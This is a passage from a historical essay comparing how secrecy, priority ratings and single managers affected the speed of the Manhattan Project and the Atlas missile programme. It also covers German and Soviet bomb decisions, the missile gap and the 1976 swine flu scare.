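Keeping the British out probably slowed the American bomb much less. Groves, the general in charge, acknowledged that the British work was valuable but said that the United States could have managed without it, though he had some motive to say so because he had run the security system that kept the British out. James Tuck, one of the 19 members of the British team at Los Alamos, suggested the explosive lenses that helped squeeze the plutonium evenly, and he might have thought of them sooner if he had arrived earlier. But the British who joined the gaseous diffusion work had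 all left it by the autumn of 1944, and Bush had been right that the Americans could build the plant without them.

Renewing the exchange also brought Klaus Fuchs to Los Alamos with the British team. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had been spying for the Soviet Union since his time in Britain. Ord describes the documents Fuchs passed on about the plutonium bomb as extremely valuable. The American fear that sharing with the British would lead to leaks was justified, though native-born Americans at Los Alamos also spied for the Soviet Union.

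### Silence in the journals

Szilard complained about secrecy inside the project, but he had earlier led efforts to keep fission research secret from the rest of the world. In early 1939 he asked Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish work on chain reactions. Joliot-Curie's team refused, and reported in *Nature* that April that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German officials met in secret to discuss fission, and the war office began its project immediately afterwards.

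In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back their own papers. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his results on graphite, and persuaded Louis Turner to withhold an article proposing what became the plutonium bomb. That spring, physicists set up a committee to review papers on uranium before journals printed them. The system relied on scientists and editors to cooperate, and a paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, still appeared in *Physical Review* that year.

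The silence on graphite may have helped hold Germany back. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and decided it would not work in a reactor. This left them dependent on heavy water, which was scarce. If Fermi had published, they might have noticed their mistake. But Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, and as far as Ord can tell, no country that needed it took any notice. German scientists might have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi, who had won a Nobel Prize.

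Stopping publication can alert other countries to secret research. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, and reported it in *Physical Review*. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flerov looked through foreign journals in a university library to see how other physicists had responded, but found no response. The leading American nuclear physicists had also stopped publishing on fission, which had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics. He concluded that the United States had made the work secret because it was trying to build a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to restart its own research.

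Ord tells a similar story without naming Flerov, and says that the Soviets drew this conclusion in 1940. Flerov's letter fits better with a later date, since a few missing papers in 1940 would have been much weaker evidence than well over a year of silence. Even in 1942, the silence could have had an innocent explanation, because many physicists had left nuclear research for radar and other war work. Flerov could judge how odd the gap was because he knew which physicists to look for and how quickly they normally published. Most readers would not have noticed it. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this clue.

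### What the Soviet Union learned about the MAUD report

Moscow had received warnings before Flerov's. In September 1941 John Cairncross, who had access to secret files as a British minister's private secretary, gave the Soviet Union a summary of the MAUD report, which covered all the British research up to then. Soviet agents later obtained the full report. By early 1942 several spies had also reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were working on a bomb.

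Lyman Briggs had left his copies of the British report in a safe, so most American physicists learned its conclusions at about the same time as Soviet intelligence, and perhaps slightly later. The secrecy rules had delayed the scientists who were supposed to receive the report at least as much as they had delayed the Soviet government.

Ord counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets. A government that did not know this risked spending a fortune for nothing. The Soviet government would have learned from the summary that a committee of leading British physicists expected a bomb within a few years, though the summary could not prove that one would work. Even so, the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists in 1943. Stalin's decisions depended on much besides the physics, including a German invasion that had come close to Moscow.

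Historians often estimate that spying advanced the Soviet bomb by one or two years. Most of that gain came from reports on reactors, plutonium and bomb design that followed the MAUD summary.

American security officers badly misjudged how well they were protecting the Manhattan Project's secrets. In *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, Aftergood (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, yet officials who wrote its internal history in 1944 still believed they had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies. Officials who cannot tell whether a project's secrets have leaked also cannot tell how much of its lead remains.

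### Whether secrecy saves time or only moves the delay

Bush thought secrecy was necessary for speed. A public request for money would have invited months of argument over a weapon that might not work. It would also have shown Germany that the American government considered a bomb worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The opposing argument is that people who are left out raise the same questions later, as the British did in 1943 and Engel did in 1945. Answering Engel took up senior officials' time during the war.

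Bush's argument is most convincing for authorisation. He sent his report to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall on 15 December 1942, all three approved it, and Roosevelt gave his final approval 13 days later. Congress could hardly have debated a $400 million programme in that time, especially one whose eventual cost was unknown. But secrecy did not always make Roosevelt quick. The previous winter, he had taken nearly eight weeks to return the Academy's report, although no congressional committee was delaying him.

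In research, secrecy between colleagues did more harm than secrecy towards outsiders. The MAUD Committee worked in secret, but its members and consultants could discuss the nuclear physics and the separation plant together. The American programme was just as closed to the public, and it also restricted what its scientists could discuss with each other. Part of the difference in results came from the committees' different questions, so the comparison cannot show how much these restrictions delayed the American work. It does show that a government could keep its project secret from the enemy and still let its scientists talk to each other.

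Secrecy's effects on production are harder to isolate. Bush wrote in December 1942 that there was a good chance of making a bomb a month by the middle of 1945, and the first bombs were ready that summer. Either secrecy caused little delay in building the plants or Bush had already allowed for the delay in his forecast. If the funding had not been hidden, Congress might have cut it off halfway through. But officials still faced the questions about spending in 1945 that they had avoided in 1943. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him that year that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Szilard understood this as an argument for using the bomb.

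## Priority, money and a single manager

Franklin Roosevelt let Vannevar Bush start planning an atomic bomb in October 1941 and approved the first production plants in June 1942. The builders then made little progress for three months, because other war programmes had already claimed most of the steel, copper and factory time they needed. Even an authorised programme has to take resources from other programmes. The US Air Force had similar trouble in the 1950s with Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile, though by then getting approvals was harder than getting metal.

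### Permission to build

Bush put the construction plan in a report of 13 June 1942 and sent it to Roosevelt four days later. According to Reed, the plan would spend $85 million on several ways of making bomb material, including a centrifuge plant, an electromagnetic plant and a pilot plant for gaseous diffusion. Reed questions the January 1942 date of Roosevelt's handwritten "OK", because on the archive's microfilm it comes right after a copy of Bush's June letter. If Roosevelt wrote the note in June, he was approving the plants, and the eight-week wait of the previous winter is less certain.

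Bush's report was vague about priority. The Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that built the bomb, quotes it in its own history. The report said that once detailed plans were far enough along, the highest priority should go to the plants that looked most promising and would do least harm to other urgent programmes. The remaining plants would get a rating only after officials had compared their needs with everyone else's. Roosevelt had therefore approved construction without deciding which programmes would give way to it.

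Money was easier to find. On 17 June Colonel James Marshall, who ran army construction in upstate New York, was ordered to Washington without explanation. He tells the story in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Colonel James C. Marshall’s Interview*, recorded in 1965. General Wilhelm Styer handed him five or six sheets of paper and told him to get $15 million at once, because the scientists' university contracts would run out on 30 June. The Chief of Engineers had orders not to ask what the money was for. Nobody in his office could sign a cheque for more than $5 million, so they sent for a first lieutenant from the Finance Department who was authorised to sign for more.

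Marshall did not believe the cost estimate, which he remembered as about $90 million for four full-scale plants. He had good reason to doubt it, because he had just seen the cost of a single TNT factory rise from $78 million to $128 million. He recalled telling the scientists that the job would cost billions, though he may have remembered his forecast as more accurate than it was.

The army formally created the Manhattan Engineer District under Marshall on 13 August. His orders conflicted. His written orders were to report to the Chief of Engineers, but Styer told him to deal with Styer's own office and tell the chief nothing. He also had spoken orders to do what the scientists' committee wanted. Another colonel, Leslie Groves, handled contacts in Washington with no written orders at all.

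### What a rating did to an order

The War Production Board controlled American industry during the war. Under its rules, every project had a priority rating, which contractors wrote on their purchase orders. A manufacturer had to accept a rated order and schedule it according to its rating. AAA was the highest rating, followed by AA-1, AA-2 and AA-3.

In late July 1942 the bomb project received a priority rating of AA-3. The Manhattan District explains that most war construction had this rating, so it helped to hide the project's importance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also barred construction projects from AA-1 and AA-2, which they kept for items such as aircraft, landing craft, rubber and high-octane petrol. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant’s Interview*, also from 1965, Conant, who was Bush's deputy, said that Marshall's trouble was that he could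 not get the priorities to build the plants. The two accounts are compatible, since the rules left Marshall little choice, but the official one makes the handicap sound rather more deliberate.

If a contractor ordered steel valves under an AA-3 rating, for example, the manufacturer would put the order behind all its AA-1 and AA-2 work. District staff contacted the manufacturer as soon as it received the order and asked when it could deliver. If the date was too late, they found out which orders were ahead of it and asked Washington for a higher rating. An AAA rating moved the valves ahead of everything with a lower rating. But the board had frozen the production schedules for some critical items, and no rating could change those. In those cases the district needed a directive, a written instruction from the board to a particular manufacturer on what to make first.

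Priority was no use to a manufacturer that couldn't get metal. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, government agencies forecast each quarter how much steel, copper and aluminium they would need, and the board divided up the supply. The district forecast badly because its engineers were still changing the designs, so it repeatedly asked for emergency allotments of some metals and returned surpluses of others. The board's steel division also issued about 1,200 directives for the district, which overrode all other steel orders.

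Copper was a harder problem because the electromagnetic plant needed so much of it for magnet coils that a high priority rating would have taken it from the makers of artillery shells. The district borrowed silver from the Treasury instead, because silver also conducts electricity well. The first estimate was 6,000 tons, but the district eventually borrowed about 14,700.

### Groves and the AAA letter

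Groves took charge of the project on 17 September 1942. According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that grew out of the electromagnetic works, he sent an officer the next day to buy 1,200 tons of uranium ore. On 19 September he visited Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, with a letter that would give him AAA priority once Nelson signed it. When Nelson resisted, Groves said he would go to Roosevelt. *Groves takes command*, an anniversary article from Los Alamos, adds that he threatened to tell the president the project would have to be cancelled because the board would not support it, and calls the threat a bluff.

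The project's rating stayed at AA-3 until March 1943, so the article goes too far when it says that the whole project had already received top priority. On 26 September 1942 Groves and the district engineer got the power to assign AAA to any item they believed they could not otherwise obtain in time. According to the Manhattan District, this was the only delegation of its kind. The board normally wanted a detailed justification for each use of AAA, but the district could not give one without revealing what it was building. Its liaison officer in Washington therefore approved each case himself and reported it to the board and the army's supply command within 24 hours.

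Conant thought the whole project had depended on the AAA rating. Between October 1942 and March 1946 the district used it for only about $77 million of orders, roughly 4% of the project's cost, but these orders were for the last few pumps and valves that a plant cannot run without. In early 1943 the district needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, which already had AA-1 ratings on 80% of its orders. With an AA-3 rating, the district would have waited behind nearly all of the company's other customers.

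Groves also gained a much simpler chain of command. On 23 September senior officials agreed to put him in executive charge of the project, under a small Military Policy Committee. Bush chaired the committee, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were Styer and an admiral. Conant recalled that it met very rarely, in Groves's office. The earlier committee of scientists lost its say in running the project.

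Groves started with advantages that Marshall had lacked. The ore was already for sale, the army had spent the summer looking for sites, and Roosevelt had approved construction. The Department of Energy argues that most of the essential pieces were in place by January 1942, including agreement in principle that the army's engineers would take part. Even so, Groves took only nine days to get a priority rating that would let him build, which Marshall had failed to get in the three months he had held the president's approval.

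### Several production methods at once

The scientists' committee had recommended in May 1942 that the government pursue every promising method, but only if the urgency of getting the bomb justified an all-out effort. Conant stressed this condition in his interview. Only the president knew enough about the rest of the war to judge whether it was met, and Conant did not know whether Roosevelt had weighed the question or decided "off the top of his head".

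In June, Bush's group hoped to narrow four methods to one or two within six months. By December they had eliminated only the centrifuge and thought it unsafe to eliminate any more. A committee of industrial engineers had just reviewed the other three methods, and *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* gives the committee's conclusions. The table's final budget shares come from Ord, and the reactor share is an estimate based on his statement that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route.

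| Method | The engineers' view, late 1942 | Estimated plant cost, December 1942 | Share of the final budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Best overall chance of success | $150 million | 27% |
| Reactors making plutonium | Many uncertainties, but possibly the quickest | $100 million | About 20% |
| Electromagnetic separation | Not yet practical for bombs, but the fastest way to get a 100-gram sample | $10 million for a small plant | 25% |

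The best argument for keeping all three methods is that none was both the safest and the fastest. The engineers gave the electromagnetic method the weakest recommendation. With separating units of the existing capacity, it would have needed at least 22,000 of them to make a kilogram a day. The engineers wanted a plant of 110 units so that physicists could measure the material's properties. The project eventually spent more than $450 million on the method.

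Bush's group also saved time by deciding to start on the full diffusion plant of 4,600 units without waiting for a ten-stage plant that engineers were already building. The engineers would learn a good deal from the smaller plant, but it would not be ready until the middle of 1943. Starting early meant that a mistake in the full plant's design would have been very expensive to correct.

The project completed its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other, but nobody in 1942 could have known which route could be dropped. Late in the war, engineers realised that each uranium separation method worked best at a different level of enrichment, and linked the plants so that one fed the next. The centrifuge, which the project had abandoned, became the most efficient method after the war, about 50 times better than the others by Ord's account. Even good engineers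 were poor at predicting which method would work best, so running several at once protected the project from their mistakes.

### The Teapot Committee and a lighter warhead

The aircraft company Convair proposed a ballistic missile to the Air Force in September 1951, and a group of the Air Force's scientific advisers judged it feasible, but a serious programme came much later. According to Mark Cleary's *The 6555th*, a history of an Air Force test unit, the Air Force set up an 11-member panel in October 1953 to evaluate its strategic missiles. The mathematician John von Neumann led the panel, which was nicknamed the Teapot Committee.

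In February 1954 the committee called for a "radical reorganization" of the missile effort. The Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb the previous August and seemed to be ahead in heavy missiles. But the committee thought the United States could catch up, because weapon designers expected to make hydrogen bombs much lighter.

A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket. Convair's Atlas would have weighed 450,000 pounds, and the committee thought that 240,000 would now be enough. A hydrogen bomb could also land further from its target and still destroy it, so the committee proposed relaxing the permitted miss from 1,500 feet to about three miles. It expected such a missile to be possible within eight years. The Air Force later allowed five miles, after the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that a one-megaton warhead would fit on the smaller missile. Designers cut the engines from five to three.

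The case for the missile depended on a forecast that others would develop lighter warheads. If warheads had stayed heavy, Atlas would have remained a huge rocket with a very difficult guidance problem. Tests in 1953 and 1954 supported the forecast by showing that lightweight hydrogen bombs worked. On 14 May 1954 the Air Force's vice chief of staff gave Atlas the service's highest research and development priority.

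Management became the main obstacle to the Air Force's missile programme once the warhead forecast had removed the technical one. Better management in 1950 could not have supplied a light warhead, and without one the Air Force had a much weaker reason to hurry. *USAF's Missile Program*, a 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that "management was the stumbling block" between 1945 and 1953.

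### Schriever's office and the 42 reviews

On 21 June 1954, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation, the Air Force ordered its research command to create a separate office for Atlas under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever. The Western Development Division opened on 1 July. Schriever soon recommended that a new engineering company, Ramo-Wooldridge, take technical direction of the whole missile, so that one group was responsible for making the parts work together. The Air Force fully approved the design in January 1955.

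Schriever's staff dealt with technical uncertainty much as Bush's group had. They pursued more than one approach to the missile's components, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and in March 1955 they proposed a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed. Titan was a two-stage rocket that would run about a year behind Atlas. Part of the argument for it was that a rival would make the Atlas contractors work harder. The Air Force secretary's office approved Titan in late April, and the Martin company had the airframe contract by October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

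But the Air Force could set priorities only for itself. Other officials still had to approve Schriever's plans and budgets, through 42 levels of review. Two decisions in the autumn of 1955 changed this. In September President Eisenhower and the National Security Council gave Atlas the highest national priority for research and development. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* adds that only the president could change that ranking, and that the defence secretary had orders to proceed with maximum urgency.

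On 8 November the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, approved a plan to simplify the paperwork. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development, had asked Hyde Gillette, a budget official, to form a committee on the problem. The "Gillette Procedures" cut the levels of review from 42 to 10, by Cleary's count.

Gillette's plan took reviews away from officials, and with them the chance to object, so it would have been hard to impose without Eisenhower's ranking. The ranking alone would have sped up the programme less. An official who agrees that a missile is urgent can still take three weeks to read a budget, and 42 such officials reading in turn would take more than two years.

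The first Atlas test flight, on 11 June 1957, lasted less than a minute. The engines lost thrust after about 24 seconds, the missile looped through its own trail of fire, and a safety officer destroyed it. A second flight failed in September. Cleary records that the third, on 17 December, was completely successful. In November 1958 an Atlas flew its full range of more than 6,300 miles. On 9 September 1959 an operational crew of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, launched one from Vandenberg in California.

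### How the intervals compare

| Step | Atomic bomb, from Bush's June 1942 report | Atlas, from the February 1954 report |
|---|---|---|
| Single manager in charge | 3 months | 5 months |
| Highest priority | 3 months, for selected items | 3 months within the Air Force, 19 months nationally |
| Full go-ahead | 6 months | 11 months |
| Fewer approvals | 3 months | 21 months |
| First success | About 3 years, a test explosion | 3 years 10 months, a test flight |
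| Weapon in military use | Just over 3 years | 5 years 7 months |

The bomb programme moved faster at almost every step, as one would expect in wartime. The June 1942 report also built on an earlier scientific review, whereas the Teapot report was itself the review. Counting from the Academy's report of November 1941 instead would make each of the bomb programme's intervals seven months longer.

Groves's appointment and his AAA authority came nine days apart, so their effects are hard to separate. They are easier to separate in the Atlas programme, where Schriever had a dedicated office and the Air Force's top priority for 14 months, but no national priority. In that time his organisation settled the three-engine design, hired its technical director, got the go-ahead and won approval for Titan. A capable manager with a service's backing could evidently start a large programme. National priority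 mattered more for getting it money and decisions as it grew.

Priority also had a different effect in each programme. In 1942 it moved a programme's factory orders ahead of others. In 1955 factories had spare capacity, and according to the magazine's 1964 article, national priority secured funding without anyone first having to show that the missile would work or was worth its cost. A government that copied the wartime rating system in peacetime would have sped up factory orders rather than funding.

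The value of a single manager is clearest where priority ratings failed. By the spring of 1944 the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago held more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the bomb project, and each contractor told the plant that its own job was the most important in the war. Because the orders all had the same rating, the plant could not use it to decide which to fill first. The Manhattan District was responsible for all of them, so it was able to rank them itself and schedule nearly the whole plant's output for about a year.

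### Waste, weak oversight and rating inflation

People who know they can have anything tend to plan badly. The Manhattan District admits that its main contractors and scientists knew they were working on the country's top job and expected to get whatever they asked for. This led to "countless last minute procurements", almost all of which needed special treatment. The board and the army's supply command complained repeatedly about delays to other programmes. The district once took a piece of manufacturing equipment bound for Russia and got Russia's agreement only later.

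The project's accounts include none of these delays. The bomb's two-billion-dollar cost leaves out whatever the armed forces lost because a factory made valves for Oak Ridge first. Conant remembered people near the top of the war effort who thought to the end that the country was wasting resources. They could not judge the bomb properly because few of them knew about it, and those who did had no way to compare its value with that of landing craft.

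The district did try to limit the damage by obtaining about 4,000 used machine tools alongside 5,000 new ones. When Los Alamos wanted 70 tools in early 1944 and manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery, district officers found them at an aircraft factory that was losing its contracts. They posted an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the tools, and kept army trucks waiting outside.

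Weak oversight is the more serious objection to the Atlas programme. Reviews are slow, but some catch mistakes, and nobody seems to have shown that the 32 levels Gillette removed were useless. Schriever's programme also relied on concurrency, which means developing the missile, its launch equipment and its support systems at the same time. In 1964 Air & Space Forces Magazine said the programme's foremost accomplishment was probably "that concurrency worked", but the magazine was close to the Air Force and was judging a programme that had succeeded. GAO's recent findings on fast-track weapons that started with immature technologies show how the same approach can go wrong.

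Priority also helps less as more projects obtain it. The bomb project's general rating rose from AA-3 to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944, but other construction projects got the same increases, so it gained no advantage over them. Even the AAA rating came to be widely shared. Between October 1944 and February 1945 the district accounted for 41% of the value of AAA orders, and the army, navy and others accounted for the rest. At the Allis-Chalmers company, nearly $10 million of AAA orders for pumps and electrical equipment still fell behind schedule in 1944. The board finally had to move about 300 machinists there from the company's main plant.

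The number of missile programmes also grew. In December 1955, three months after Eisenhower's decision on Atlas, the Air Force ordered Thor, a shorter-range missile that it hoped to have sooner. Atlas, Titan and Thor then needed many of the same engineers and test facilities. Schriever's office managed all three, so it could settle some of these conflicts itself, but it had no such authority over army and navy missiles.

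## How perceived urgency led to programmes refused, hurried or mistaken

Officials who feared that an enemy would build the weapon first gave Groves his AAA authority and Schriever his national priority. Fear of a rival or of a deadline may explain a government's speed better than the quality of the assessment it receives. If so, a government would speed up when its fears changed, even if the evidence stayed the same, and would not act on a sound assessment when it saw no danger soon. Cases from 1939 to 1979 allow a rough test of both predictions.

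### An early start in Germany

By the end of April 1939, the physical chemist Paul Harteck and other German scientists were alerting the army to uranium as a possible new explosive, according to The New York Review of Books. Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt three months later. By August the German army had a research programme under the physicist Kurt Diebner, although *Lightning War*, by the historian Mark Walker (2024), dates the project from the invasion of Poland in September. The Army Ordnance Office, which developed and bought weapons, then took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin.

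The scientists told the army that a bomb was possible in principle. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, wrote that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any existing one (Walker 2005, *Eine Waffenschmiede?*). In July 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported that a reactor would produce a second possible explosive, now called plutonium.

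Nobody turned these remarks into an assessment that an official could act on. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) point out in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Heisenberg gave the explosive half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and that he described something closer to a runaway reactor than a bomb. His reports did not give a critical mass, an estimate of the damage or a date for a bomb.

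Until late 1941 few people in Germany saw any need for a nuclear weapon, because Germany had conquered most of Europe and most Germans thought the war was nearly won. The army's choice of reactor shows how little hurry there was. After the physicist Walther Bothe's measurements suggested that graphite was unsuitable, his colleague Wilhelm Hanle traced the problem to impurities. According to Walker, army officials thought Hanle was probably right, but they chose heavy water because it looked cheaper than very pure graphite. The Americans later built both graphite and heavy-water reactors.

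News of a rival did not change the army's attitude either, or lead to a larger programme. In September 1941 von Weizsäcker sent the armed forces a Swedish newspaper report about Allied work on an atomic bomb. He also told the education ministry that the Americans were ahead in nuclear physics.

### A deadline that ruled out the bomb

In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. The army decided to hand the uranium project back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. The Army Ordnance Office summarised the project's results in a report for a review conference in February 1942. Popp and colleagues found praise for plutonium as an explosive in the report's opening and closing pages, but no record of work on it in the technical chapters, which were based on about 140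 secret papers. The office concluded that nobody could yet reliably judge the prospects for an explosive.

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, was looking for new weapons when he met German nuclear physicists in June 1942. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Heisenberg told the military delegation he was sceptical that a bomb was feasible, and the Germans gave up the idea of building one. Gottstein, a Munich physicist, says Speer did offer to support a small reactor project as a possible source of electricity.

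Speer could still find money for a weapon he believed in. According to Popp and colleagues, he started the V-2 rocket programme only after the physicists had convinced him that a bomb was futile. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, compared with an estimated 10 million for all the wartime nuclear work. Engineers had been developing the rocket for years, so Speer could judge it much more easily than a bomb described only in a few lines of a report on reactors.

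His refusal was almost certainly correct. The Americans needed about three years from August 1942 to make their first four bombs. A German project moving at the same speed from June 1942 would have finished in the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered. Popp and colleagues think that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that it might have made a few plutonium bombs only if it had started a large project by about mid-1940. Germany defeated France that summer, so its leaders had little reason to want a bomb, and they felt no urgency until it was too late for one to help them.

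### The dispute over why Germany held back

The argument about the German scientists began soon after the war. It died down around 1949 and revived seven years later, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. Much of it has concerned Heisenberg's motives. In 1993 the writer Thomas Powers argued that Heisenberg had resisted Hitler by denying him the bomb. Paul Lawrence Rose replied in 1998 that Heisenberg sympathised with the Nazis and failed because he did not understand the physics well enough.

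Powers relied partly on an April 1941 letter from Rudolf Ladenburg, a physicist in exile in the United States, who had heard from Berlin that Heisenberg was delaying the work as much as he could. Walker rejects this, arguing that the surviving papers document Heisenberg's work thoroughly and contain no sign of deliberate delay, though Heisenberg did not push for weapons as hard as he might have.

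The main dispute today is between Walker and Popp's group. According to Popp and colleagues, Walker thinks Germany had no large programme because the army gave a new weapon low priority while Germany was winning the war and had to concentrate on short-term projects once it was losing. He thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues "disagree sharply". They argue that the German programme never started, rather than failed, because the scientists never tried to design a bomb. They think the greatest obstacle was the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

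In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, Reed (2025) listed several causes, including poor coordination, low priority and limited resources. His paper with Popp and de Klerk a year later puts much more weight on the missing memorandum.

Walker's explanation fits the decision of 1942 better, because the order of December 1941 applied to research in general and would have applied to a well-designed bomb project too. Popp's group better explains why nobody made a serious case in 1940, when there was still time. But a German memorandum might not have achieved much even then, because the German government was less afraid of losing than the British government that Frisch and Peierls wrote for. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside the official project, outlined a reactor for producing plutonium, and nobody in the project took notice.

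### What the Allies believed about Germany

The Allied programmes depended heavily on the belief that Germany was racing them. Ladenburg wrote to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American Uranium Committee, that many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg. He also passed on advice that the Americans should hurry if they did not want to be too late. Briggs did not redirect his committee towards a bomb. Three months later he still had no American design to put before the president, and the alarming report about Germany evidently did not make up for that.

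Later evidence suggested that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists whom any bomb project would have needed. In Britain, Rudolf Peierls followed this literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs surveyed the latest six months of papers and found little to alarm them. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, noticed a German paper whose authors seemed unaware of a decisive point, but he warned that they might be pretending.

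Popp and colleagues, who collected these examples, accept that no careful intelligence officer could have treated them as proof. Wrongly assuming that Germany had no bomb would have been far more dangerous than wrongly assuming that it was close to one. Belief in a German rival had helped to start the Manhattan Project, but by 1944 the project was also too large to stop, even without that belief.

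### Stalin's orders of 1942 and 1945

On 28 September 1942 the Soviet State Defence Committee, which Stalin chaired, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and to report the following spring on whether a bomb or a nuclear fuel was possible. The order came five months after Flerov's letter and a year after Soviet intelligence received its summary of the MAUD report. Igor Kurchatov took charge of the small project in early 1943.

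The committee issued this order while the German army was fighting its way into Stalingrad and the Soviet Union was in extreme danger. But a bomb could not have helped for years, and the danger made people and materials scarcer. The German invasion had interrupted Soviet uranium research in 1941 for the same reason. Soviet scientists also had some grounds for thinking that Germany was not building a bomb. According to Popp and colleagues, they concluded this from a wartime book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg had edited.

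The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, on 20 August, Stalin's committee put a Special Committee in charge of building a Soviet bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, led the Special Committee, and a new directorate was to build the laboratories, mines and factories. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Soviet physicists knew most of the relevant physics before Hiroshima. Fuchs and other spies had told them about the plutonium bomb in detail, and Truman had mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in July. If the scientific evidence had determined the speed of the response, the large programme should have started months earlier. The Soviet government started it two weeks after Hiroshima, but had taken a year to act on the MAUD summary. This difference is good evidence that a visible threat can matter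 more than further scientific detail.

However, fear of the United States explains only part of the change. Hiroshima also proved that the weapon worked. Until then Stalin had to rely on physicists and on spies who might have been passing on a deception. The end of the war against Germany had also freed soldiers, engineers and factories, and Soviet forces had captured German uranium. According to Ord, Kurchatov thought this uranium brought forward the first reactor for making plutonium by about a year.

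### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. On 7 November a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret report, which became known as the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. Eisenhower had asked the panel to study fallout shelters, but its members widened the subject to the survival of American nuclear forces. They warned that the Soviet Union might soon have enough intercontinental missiles to threaten American bombers on the ground.

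A month after Sputnik, the Gaither panel recommended planning for 600 intercontinental ballistic missiles instead of 80, along with other new forces and a large shelter programme. The plan would have cost about $44 billion over five years. Eisenhower refused most of the shelter spending and approved a smaller increase in missiles, so the panel had much less immediate effect than its frightening conclusions might suggest.

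The fear of Soviet superiority grew anyway. Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, in the summer of 1958. He recalled in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that Air Force and CIA analysts expected several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. In his first summer he worked 70-hour weeks to catch up on secret studies of the problem. He did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it.

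By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the forecast missiles did not exist. Ellsberg gives the actual Soviet total as four, all at one site, against about 40 American Atlas and Titan missiles. The official American estimate that September was 10 to 25 launchers, which also contradicted the forecasts. The early Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, and Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for better ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

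The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce, and too readily assumed that the factories were producing it. They had made a similar error a few years earlier, when they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of one type of long-range bomber, but only 93 were ever built. Soviet secrecy made both errors possible.

The American missile programme predated fears of a missile gap, as Atlas already had the highest national priority in 1955, but those fears helped to justify building many more missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, most of them the newer Minuteman type. The Kennedy administration settled on that number after it knew that the gap was false. Even after the intelligence was corrected, the Air Force and members of Congress wanted more.

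### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections, and one died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in samples from four soldiers, including the dead man. The virus resembled the one believed to have caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about half a million Americans. The health secretary who inherited the resulting programme requested *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which reconstructs what followed the discovery.

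The CDC's scientists had reasons to worry. The virus had apparently spread from person to person, and nobody under 50 would have antibodies from an earlier infection. Many specialists also believed that major changes in the virus happened about once a decade and always caused a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading virologist, had just predicted one in the *New York Times*, citing a supposed 11-year cycle of 1946, 1957 and 1968. Neustadt and Fineberg judged the evidence for such cycles scanty.

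Investigators then looked hard for further cases. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits at Fort Dix had caught the virus, but only 13 had fallen ill. Nobody found a case elsewhere in the world before the flu season ended in March, except among people who had been near pigs.

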